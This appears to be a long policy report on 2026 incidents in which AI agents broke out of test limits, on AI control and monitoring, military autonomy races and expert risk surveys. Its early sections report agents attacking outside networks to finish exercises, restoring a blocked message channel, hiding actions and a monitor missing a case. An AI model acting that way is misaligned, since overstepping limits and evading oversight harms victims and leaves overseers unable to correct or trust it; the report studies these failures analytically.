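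Other developers' models may soon do the same. OpenAI expects many of them, including freely available ones, to reach comparable abilities. In August 2026 Kimi K3 was still some way behind. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reported that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. OpenAI could stop its own agents, but no developer could stop a freely available model running on other people's computers.

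An accidental intrusion could also look like a deliberate one. If OpenAI's agents had looked for answers on a foreign defence ministry's servers, the ministry would have traced the intrusion to an American company, and for several days nobody at that company could have explained it. A government might reasonably have suspected espionage, especially during a crisis. None of the known victims was of this kind, but nobody had chosen them.

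### The case that they were bad tests

Sceptics make three partly correct points in reply: the tests were badly specified, the organisations contained the problem quickly, and the agents had no hostile intent.

The tests had faults. Higgins argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and that alarmed commentators repeated the industry's story about how powerful the agents were. Security specialists who spoke to Axios for *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) were more surprised by the companies' lack of controls than by the agents.

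Better instructions might not have been enough. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. One OpenAI agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and went on to consider the goal. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, because it continued in most reruns.

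Speed is the weakest of the three points. Some breaches went unnoticed for months, and OpenAI resumed its tests in July without understanding what one of its teams had seen in May.

| Incident | First known breach of limits | Noticed by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on its own network | 12 May | An OpenAI team, late May; the alarm that led to the full investigation came on 19 July | Under three weeks to the first sighting, 68 days to the alarm |
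| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Six days at most |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April | Anthropic, 24 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | About seven months |
| AISI's agents | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | Three days |

The evidence supports the claim that the agents meant no harm. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report on the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) also rejects the idea of a revolt but accepts that the systems pose risks.

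Knowing that an agent attacked only to finish an exercise does little to help the victim. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) compares the incidents to the worm that a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released in 1988. The program only copied itself from machine to machine, yet within a day it had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Intent matters more for predicting what comes next. An agent that attacks only to finish an exercise will probably stop if it is given a solvable one, whereas an agent with aims of its own might not.

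### What the incidents show about the more serious meanings

All these agents exceeded their limits in one task. None is known to have resisted being switched off. In its own cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

Some behaviour in the other cases came closer to resisting correction. OpenAI repaired the system that its agents had been misusing, but the repair failed because the agents had restored their channel for exchanging messages by the day the rebuild was complete. They were looking for another route to the answers, and there is no sign that they were trying to keep OpenAI from stopping them. AISI's agent concealed its actions from the people it was trying to deceive but not, as far as AISI has reported, from AISI. An agent that used both this persistence and this concealment against its own operators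 would be resisting correction.

Anthropic's investigation also gives a small example of people handing over decisions to AI. To look for further cases, the company searched about 481 million records of its models' work. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The company had little choice but to use AI to check its models' work, because spending one minute on each of the 481 million records would have taken one person about 4,000 years of full-time work.

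Such checks can fail in the same way as the model they are checking. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. People can still take this work back by running fewer agents, so they have not lost control in the third sense. But taking it back becomes more expensive as the number of agents grows.

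### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI by much the same means as they use for other powerful technologies. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool, which they think should not be treated as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

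In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply their view of AI as a normal technology to the 2026 incidents. They distinguish alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, from control, which means limiting what a model can do however it behaves. Control includes isolation, monitoring and restricted permissions. They believe that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

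Kapoor and Narayanan write that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will need new research as the agents improve, so they stop short of saying that ordinary safeguards are enough. They also concede that in the original essay they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too sure that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as hacking.

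Anthropic's results mostly support an emphasis on control. Its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in all the cases it tested, and the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main attacks. Retraining helped less. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 percent of the time.

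Their belief that dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for society to react is harder to accept. As evidence, they cite the wide publicity these agents attracted while still bad at hiding and far from causing serious harm. But investigators find the agents that hide badly. Anthropic missed one case for about seven months even though the model had made no attempt to conceal it, and a model that did conceal its actions could go unnoticed for longer.

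The disagreement should become easier to judge as developers improve their tests. If agents rarely overstep in environments that have several working safeguards, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been right about control. If more capable agents keep escaping such environments, control is not keeping up with capabilities, and developers will depend much more on alignment.

### Are AI safety and autonomous weapons different problems?

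Horowitz and Kahn argue in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is a different problem from autonomous weapons. They worry that Congress is mixing the two. Senators, alarmed by the AI companies' warnings, have drafted dozens of pages of detailed rules on the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and AI in general.

For the weapons in use today, they are largely right. A drone that recognises vehicles needs only a small program with one function. It may mistake a bus for a truck, but it cannot search another organisation's servers for a better picture. OpenAI's agents failed in almost the opposite way, because they were capable enough to find routes that nobody had considered. The remedies also differ. An army can reduce the drone's errors with more varied training images and realistic trials, but these would not have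 protected Hugging Face, and isolating a test network would not have saved the aircraft that Patriot shot down.

The separation is less clear in targeting software such as Maven, which reportedly included Claude during the war with Iran. Horowitz and Kahn do not count such software as a weapon, but biased reasoning would be dangerous there too. A model that discounts evidence against finishing its task might give too little weight to signs that a building on its target list had become a school. Nobody has shown this in a military system, and the known cases all come from hacking exercises. An army could test for it by adding such signs to old target files and checking whether the model's recommendation changed.

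### When the two problems would merge

The problems would merge if a general-purpose agent could give orders to weapons. A commander might tell an agent to stop a convoy before it reaches a bridge. The agent is allowed to use six drones, but all are out of range. A neighbouring unit has closer drones that the agent is not allowed to use. An agent that behaved like OpenAI's would look for a way to use them anyway. An attack with those drones would be a loss of control even if each one were a simple machine that worked as its makers intended.

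Capable civilian robots could combine the problems even if no army chose to. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving an enemy. They imagine hijacked drones and vehicles carrying explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out. The attacker could be a state or an AI system acting outside human control.

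This danger depends on both robots that are mobile, good with their hands and equipped with enough computing power, and AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Vermeer and colleagues found no expert consensus on when such AI might arrive. For most robots, they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, and they think existing security practices could manage those risks if people applied them properly. Their paper does not cover robots that an enemy builds for the battlefield.

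They recommend designing robots for specialised jobs and banning combinations of abilities that are too risky. Horowitz and Kahn also prefer narrow software in weapons, partly because it is easier to test. Both recommendations would help to keep the problems separate, but only while buyers follow them. An army that wanted one operator to direct thousands of drones would have a strong reason to put a general-purpose agent between the operator and the drones.

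## Is falling behind a rival the greater danger?

The Pentagon's official answer is yes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on 9 January 2026 that "speed wins" in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and told his staff that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", though he did not define alignment.

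Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification rules among the possible barriers. Officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes this strategy as the Pentagon's third such plan in four years.

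The strategy covers uses of AI from office chatbots to agents that would help plan campaigns and carry out strikes. A chatbot that drafts a poor memo does little harm, so trying it early makes sense. The same trade-off is much harder to defend for software that proposes targets. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk for any use.

### The case for speed

An army that waits for a weapon to become reliable may have to fight without it. The harm from waiting is also easy to overlook, because investigators examine a drone strike on the wrong vehicle but not the deaths that an unapproved drone might have prevented.

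In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement. Its engineers can find a fault in each failed mission and correct it in the next batch. Suppose every revision makes a drone 5 percent more effective. An army that revises its drones monthly would make them about 80 percent more effective in a year, compared with 5 percent for an army that revises them annually.

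Others expect the same kind of advantage. Annett predicts in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* that the speed and quality of decisions will be decisive. Andreasen (2026), who lived in Kyiv and watched how Ukrainians used drones, concludes in *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan* that the US Army would struggle in such a fight.

Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to experiment with autonomous systems in its own training and exercises, and to study systematically how the systems behave and where they fail. Their argument does not require less testing, so someone could accept everything they write about Russia and still oppose waivers for testing rules.

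### What a lead would consist of

Armies lose small drones quickly, so production matters a lot. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that Russia has concentrated on a few models, while Ukraine uses dozens if not hundreds. Having only a few models makes it easier to mass-produce drones, repair them and train soldiers to use them, but it also leaves an enemy fewer designs to counter. China has enormous industrial capacity. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States. That figure covers all equipment, so it is weak evidence about autonomous systems.

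Combat data are harder to buy. Recognition software needs pictures of real vehicles under camouflage, in smoke and in bad light, along with records of what went wrong. Hegseth claims the United States has an advantage here because no other military can replicate its two decades of operations. But much of that experience comes from wars against insurgents, who had no air force and little ability to jam signals. Maven's training on images of Afghanistan helped little in Ukraine, so old data may be worth less than he suggests.

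Bondar and Mande think the United States is furthest behind in software that coordinates many machines. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building their own system on top of Maven or beside it. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Ukraine's Delta, by contrast, joins every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. Bondar and Mande blame how the Pentagon organises the work, not a shortage of money or talent. If they are right, approving products faster could worsen the problem by adding more systems that do not work together.

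The last component is people who know how to use the technology. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. That is about half of the department's three million staff. However, many use it for routine office work, which does not prepare them to supervise a swarm that is being jammed.

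### How far has China got?

The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on China, published in December 2025, mostly covers 2024. It gives two reasons for urgency: China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, and its language models have been catching up with American ones. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes officials who consider such models useful for cyber operations, military decisions and influence campaigns.

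The findings on autonomy are less alarming. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that Chinese firms advertised uncrewed systems that used AI to navigate and coordinate with each other. People generally still had to enter fixed targets in advance, fly the machines remotely or give them extensive instructions. The AI features were either modest or only promised. China also lacked advanced AI chips, although its companies were stockpiling them and evading export controls. Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

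This evidence is about two years old, and an air show is a poor guide to what an army keeps secret. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* describes a September 2025 parade where China displayed more, including uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. But a parade does not show whether a machine can find a target by itself.

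*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and delivery deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas quickly. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others concerned finding ships and submarines, which China would need to do in a war with the United States over Taiwan.

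A request shows only what a buyer wants. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects produced working systems or whether the PLA adopted them, and they found no requests for major weapons. Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because a supplier has at least agreed to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still led.

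The PLA may also struggle to use what it buys. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) identifies several weaknesses, partly from interviews with American, Asian and Australian personnel who have dealt with Chinese forces. A military commander and a political commissar share authority in Chinese units, which could slow decisions in combat. Corruption may have left the PLA with defective weapons and falsified training records. The PLA could also have serious difficulty quickly finding and attacking targets it had not planned for. Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance studies that mostly stress Chinese strengths, and many of their interviewees serve countries that might have to fight China.

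Some Chinese military writers share the concern about command. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the PLA's newspaper consider drone warfare too fast for their chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers decide for themselves. Software might offer a way around this, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want decision-support systems partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. If the Party does not trust its officers, it might let software choose targets, or it might distrust the software too.

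This is good evidence that China is making a broad and determined effort, but it is not evidence that China leads in weapons that choose their own targets.

### Has autonomy decided any battles?

A lead in autonomous systems matters more if the systems win battles than if they only add to attrition, the gradual wearing down of both sides' people and equipment. Drones carry out most strikes in Ukraine, but that doesn't explain why either army gains ground. CSIS concludes in *Seven Contemporary Insights* that "Ukraine is not a drone war" and that drones extend what people can do without replacing them.

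In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues studied mainly larger drones in conflicts such as those in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare, and needed support from other forces. Stephen Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that the war in Ukraine looked less revolutionary than many people thought, and that results still depended heavily on how well troops dispersed, used cover and combined their weapons.

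Both works appeared before FPV drones with onboard guidance became common, so they cannot settle the question for 2026. Their general point still holds, because each side adapts to the other's new weapons. Russia's Rubicon drone units, for example, have changed the fighting by attacking Ukrainian drone control centres, standardising procedures and sharing lessons quickly. Their success owes much to organisation. It also gives Ukraine a reason to want more autonomy, since drones that need no pilot would leave fewer people for Russia to target.

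Attrition can still decide a war. Oleksandr Yakovenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Drones, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Russia was advancing "step by step" and that two more years of such advances would make defence impossible. He sells drones, so he has an interest in making the threat sound urgent, but the mechanism is plausible. If onboard guidance let one army use half as many drones per hit for two years, it could exhaust its enemy without winning a dramatic battle.

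A war over Taiwan might depend on different abilities than the war in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) warns that China may be preparing for an advanced form of uncrewed warfare that does not suit wars of attrition, though its approach may prove better over time. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*, the PLA relied heavily on drones in simulated operations in the Taiwan Strait, which ended with precision airdrops to support a landing. The first few days of a landing could decide the war, so even a short-lived lead might matter more there than it has in Ukraine.

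### When racing makes sense

Game theory helps explain why two governments might race even if both would rather not. Suppose each must either race, fielding autonomous weapons quickly with little testing, or show restraint, fielding them only after thorough trials. A government that races loses 2 points through accidents and failures. One that shows restraint while its rival races loses 4 points because it falls behind. If both show restraint, neither gains or loses.

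If being first is worth 4, a government that races alone gets 4 minus 2, or 2. The table gives one government's results, and its rival faces the same choices.

| Being first is worth 4 | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 0 | −4 |
| Race | 2 | −2 |

Racing gives each government a higher score in both columns, so both race and each ends up with −2. Both would prefer 0, but neither can reach it by acting alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

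If being first is worth only 1, a government that races alone gets 1 minus 2, or −1. Nothing else changes.

| Being first is worth 1 | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 0 | −4 |
| Race | −1 | −2 |

Each side's best choice is now to match what the other does. This is a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating if each trusts the other. With these numbers, a government should show restraint if it thinks its rival has more than a two-in-three chance of doing the same. Robert Jervis applied both games to arms competition in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

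Which table applies therefore depends on what governments believe about being first. Bondar and Mande compare coordinating software to the first nuclear weapon, which in their view gave its owner an advantage for a generation. The first table applies to a government that believes this. A government that thinks autonomy mainly adds to attrition, and does not want to attack anyone, gains little from being first, so the second table probably applies. If its loss from falling behind were also less than 2, restraint would be its best choice whatever the rival did.

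In his sentence about imperfect alignment, Hegseth in effect claims that falling behind is worse than haste. That is true in both tables, but in the second it justifies racing only if the rival is likely to race too. The short deadlines in the PLA's requests make it plausible that the PLA will race, but they do not show how much testing it does before fielding a system, and the amount of testing is the difference between racing and restraint here.

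Announcing a race can also help to cause one. In the second table, Chinese leaders' best choice would be restraint if they put the chance of American restraint at 70 percent. If Hegseth's strategy lowered that estimate to 50 percent, their best choice would be to race.

Restraint is also hard to prove. Satellite images can show how many launchers a country has, but not how many trials a program has passed. In its report on China, the Department of War promises to make America's "peaceful intentions" clear and to be so strong that nobody considers aggression. The same report finds that Beijing believes both American parties want to contain China. Taiwan's preparations may also look different to each side. *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that Taiwan's legislature approved NT$240 billion (US$7.3 billion) over six years for uncrewed systems. Taiwan can reasonably call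 this defence, while Chinese planners may treat it as a reason to buy more drones.

The tables leave out the harm one side's haste does to the other, for example when an untested weapon fires on a foreign ship. If each government's haste also lowered its rival's score by 3 points, both numbers in the right-hand column would fall by 3. The best choice in each table would stay the same, because a government cannot avoid that loss by changing its own behaviour. Mutual haste can therefore make everyone less safe without giving either side a reason to slow down alone. Probasco and colleagues want the United States to discuss decision-support systems with China to reduce this danger, although they think a binding agreement is unlikely.

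### Why a lead may be worth less than it looks

An unreliable weapon may bring no advantage. After Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force restricted it so tightly that, in Hawley's view, it was effectively out of the war. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that Hegseth's strategy measures success by how fast the Pentagon adopts AI rather than how well it works. The objection is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But he told the managers of the main projects to focus their monthly reports on deployment speed, so they have more reason to release a system than to hold it back.

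Supporters of fielding weapons quickly can reply that armies often make weapons reliable by using them. Suppose one army fields a drone now that succeeds in 30 percent of missions, and another waits six months for a version that succeeds in 60 percent. Each flies 1,000 missions a month. After a year, both have 3,600 successes. If the enemy finds a defence against both versions after nine months, the first army has 2,700 successes and the second only 1,800. Fielding a drone early can therefore be the better choice even when it is half as good, as long as its failures do not kill the army's own soldiers or make them refuse to use it.

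That calculation applies to an army at war. A country at peace loses nothing on the battlefield during the six months unless a war starts, and it gets no combat data from the early version. Having weapons ready sooner may deter an attack, but only if the enemy believes they work. Telling officials to judge risks as if they were at war hides this difference.

Rivals can also copy an advance, which makes the nuclear comparison less encouraging than Bondar and Mande suggest. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Drone ideas may spread faster. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, trace how quickly Chinese analysts spot new methods in Ukraine and how the PLA turns them into training, purchases and new units. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls this effort the most systematic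 of any outside power, though China can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting.

Russia can fill some of the gaps. InternetUA's *Росія навчає Китай застосовувати реактивні дрони, які атакують Україну* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that Russia is teaching Chinese troops to use jet-powered drones together with ground forces. Both countries took part in an exercise in the Chelyabinsk region that involved more than 500 drones and 47,000 personnel from eight countries.

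Copying weakens the case for racing because it reduces both what the leader gains and what the follower loses. If it fell behind, the United States could copy too. The counterargument is that an army can copy a drone much more easily than the habits of the people who use it. China can read about Delta, but its officers may still have to ask permission before acting. A leader who keeps improving may also stay ahead if rivals are always copying older versions.

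### Which facts would show whether speed or care wins?

The most useful measure is how long a lead lasts. For each important new method in Ukraine, such as fibre-optic control or terminal guidance, researchers could record when one army first used it widely, when the other had an effective defence and when the other had its own version. If the gaps are usually a few weeks, being first is worth little and reliability matters more. The case for speed is much stronger if the gaps usually last a year or more and the army without the new method loses ground in the meantime.

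Evidence about China would have to come from how its drones perform rather than from its plans. Exercises in which Chinese drones found moving targets under jamming, without preset coordinates, would show that the Pentagon's 2024 description is out of date. Signs that the PLA was fielding such drones before they had passed realistic trials would show that China was racing in the sense that matters for the tables.

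The Pentagon could produce the best evidence about its own choice to waive requirements for speed. Each waiver from the Barrier Removal Board lets a system skip a requirement that similar systems had to meet. Officials could follow both groups for two years and compare how often the systems failed, how many accidents they caused and how many units stopped using them. The results would favor speed if the systems with waivers reached troops months earlier and performed about as well, but the time saved would have no value if troops had switched many of them off.

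## How do experts rank the risks, and why do they disagree?

American national security practitioners most often name misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat from AI, but they rank a different danger first when asked about armed forces. An international panel of AI specialists gave a third ranking. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from how surveys group the risks, which years they cover and whose losses count.

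### What American practitioners fear

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, invited 350 people to take a survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 111 completed it. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included retired generals, senior diplomats and intelligence officials.

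When respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security, 72 percent included adversarial misuse and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third place at 39 percent each.

The top-ranked option was very broad. Its examples included both biological and cyber weapons, which require different skills, materials and defences. If, for example, half the people who chose it were thinking only of biological weapons and the other half only of cyber weapons, each would have scored 36 percent as a separate option. Both would then have ranked below the other three threats, and disinformation would have come first.

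Forty-two people answered the optional cyber questions for specialists. About 52 percent rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws a critical risk, and 57 percent expected AI to favour attackers, though 88 percent expected it to bring large gains for defenders. Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons. Thirteen thought AI favoured the attacker and three thought it favoured the defender. Respondents worried more about biological weapons than chemical ones because a pathogen can spread by itself. The two groups answered different questions, so the results do not show which kind of weapon practitioners fear more.

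### Military and nuclear risks

For AI in the armed forces, respondents again ranked their top three concerns. The IST gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, which produced this order:

1. AI speeds up military decisions until commanders can no longer keep control (in the top three of 62 percent).
2. Fully autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation.
3. Adversaries' AI erodes American technological superiority.

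Respondents also worried about swarms that overwhelm US defences and about software failures that start an unintended escalation.

The first and third concerns conflict, because a commander who cannot keep up needs slower machines or more time, while an army that fears losing its lead wants faster ones. Of the same people, 59 percent also named speed of response among the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. Asked to weigh speed against safety in AI development, 38 percent chose a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Only 2 percent strongly favoured speed. The question was about AI in general, but the answers suggest limited support in this group for the Pentagon's view that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

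Fifty-four percent of the experts expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. The experts agreed much less on what kind of conflict AI would bring. About 32 percent were unsure, 23 percent expected new conflict between great powers, 19 percent expected more frequent regional wars, and 15 percent expected no significant change.

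Forty-two people, mostly specialists in defence or in weapons of mass destruction, answered the nuclear questions. Half were concerned about adding AI to the systems that leaders use to command nuclear forces, 21 percent were positive and the rest had mixed or neutral views. Sixty-two percent put wrong or ambiguous recommendations from AI among their top three risks, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. The difficulty of seeing how a system reached its conclusion came third, at 52 percent.

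In their written answers, the nuclear respondents feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. Several said they might come to trust rule-based software, whose steps can be traced, but distinguished it from language models, whose output an officer could not check in the minutes available. Some worried that a smaller state that doubted it could survive a first strike might build a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically, and that the system might malfunction. The benefit they mentioned most was better verification of nuclear arms agreements.

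### Where practitioners would draw red lines

The IST also asked which uses of AI should be off limits to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96 percent |
| No autonomous control of nuclear command systems | 89 percent |
| No autonomous military action that could cause escalation between states | 70 percent |
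| No autonomous cyber operations | 67 percent |
| No autonomous escalation of an operation | 65 percent |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56 percent |
| No use of AI for mass surveillance | 52 percent |

Fully autonomous lethal weapons ranked second among the military concerns, yet the red line against them had the second-lowest support. These results are compatible because someone can fear a weapon and still want their own side to have it, or doubt that an enemy would respect a ban. Governments also give up little by agreeing that only humans may launch nuclear weapons, because none openly proposes to do otherwise, whereas armies are already testing drones that choose their own targets.

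The 56 percent figure doesn't show how strongly some respondents felt about lethal autonomy. One compared autonomous weapons aimed at people to weapons of mass destruction and added that "we don't generally sell WMDs in supermarkets". Asked more broadly whether the United States should seek arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, 61 percent said yes and 10 percent said no. But respondents had more faith in domestic safeguards. About three-quarters rated testing and evaluation effective against catastrophic risks, and they rated international coordination least effective.

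### A one-in-three chance of losing control?

The median respondent estimated a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, and many clustered near the two ends of that range, so the median does not represent a shared view.

Respondents may also have had different events in mind. The Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, describes the scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". It also wrongly presents the 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected this to happen, when it is the median of the probabilities they gave. If a single agent exceeding its limits counts as loss of control, the right answer was close to 100 percent, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five days before the survey closed. A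 much lower answer is reasonable if the loss must be permanent.

The other forecasts suggest that many respondents did not expect loss of control to be deadly on a vast scale. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave a lower figure, commonly between 1 and 5 percent, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Someone who gave 33 percent for loss of control and 3 percent for such a catastrophe must think that loss of control, if it happened, would have at most a 1 in 11 chance of killing that many people before 2050.

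The IST also asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35 percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to choose. The report's foreword stresses that a majority put the actual risk at or above their own limit. But that majority was 61 percent of only 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of everyone who took part.

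### How far to trust the survey

The IST recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. The results from this convenience sample therefore describe the people who answered, not the whole profession. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue. All respondents were based in the United States, and all saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour options near the top of a list.

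The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so few if any answers can reflect that summer's public disclosures. Respondents might now give higher estimates for loss of control, but they might also be more confident that companies can detect such cases, since several companies did.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) calls the Future of Life Institute both a partner and a supporter, and lists catastrophic loss of control among the project's topics. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

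The partnership is more likely to have affected the questions than the answers. A survey commissioned by a drone manufacturer might have asked less about extinction and more about how delays harm soldiers. However, the respondents do not appear to have been selected to raise alarm about AI, since they ranked misuse far above ceding agency to AI and mostly considered extinction very unlikely. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, calls the report a high-quality snapshot of the fears and expectations behind AI policy. That description is fair, as long as readers remember that the survey had few respondents.

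### What 272 AI specialists ranked first

A larger and more international study gives a different list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led by a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

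The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

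| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 percent | 12 percent |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0 percent | 11 percent |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 percent | 5 to 10 percent |

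The order within this group means very little, because the average scores differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale and the margins of error for the chances of catastrophe overlap. For weapons and cyberattacks, for example, the 95 percent range is 15.1 to 27.5 percent.

The order also changes with the measure. False information has a higher average severity than misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's), but misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17 percent. Competition ties for first in average severity, but with precautions its chance of catastrophe is lower than that of environmental harm or of inequality and unemployment. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent and concentration of power second with 23.5 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth by that measure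 but twentieth by severity.

The AI specialists' estimate of 21 percent does not show that they are more pessimistic than the American practitioners, who gave 1 to 5 percent, because the two groups used different definitions of catastrophe. The specialists' definition includes financial losses of $100 billion, which a wave of cybercrime could cause without killing anyone, while the IST's requires more than 10 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts on a subject often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Their participants were AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and 79 percent of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America, so the study is weak evidence of how Chinese or Ukrainian officials would rank the same dangers.

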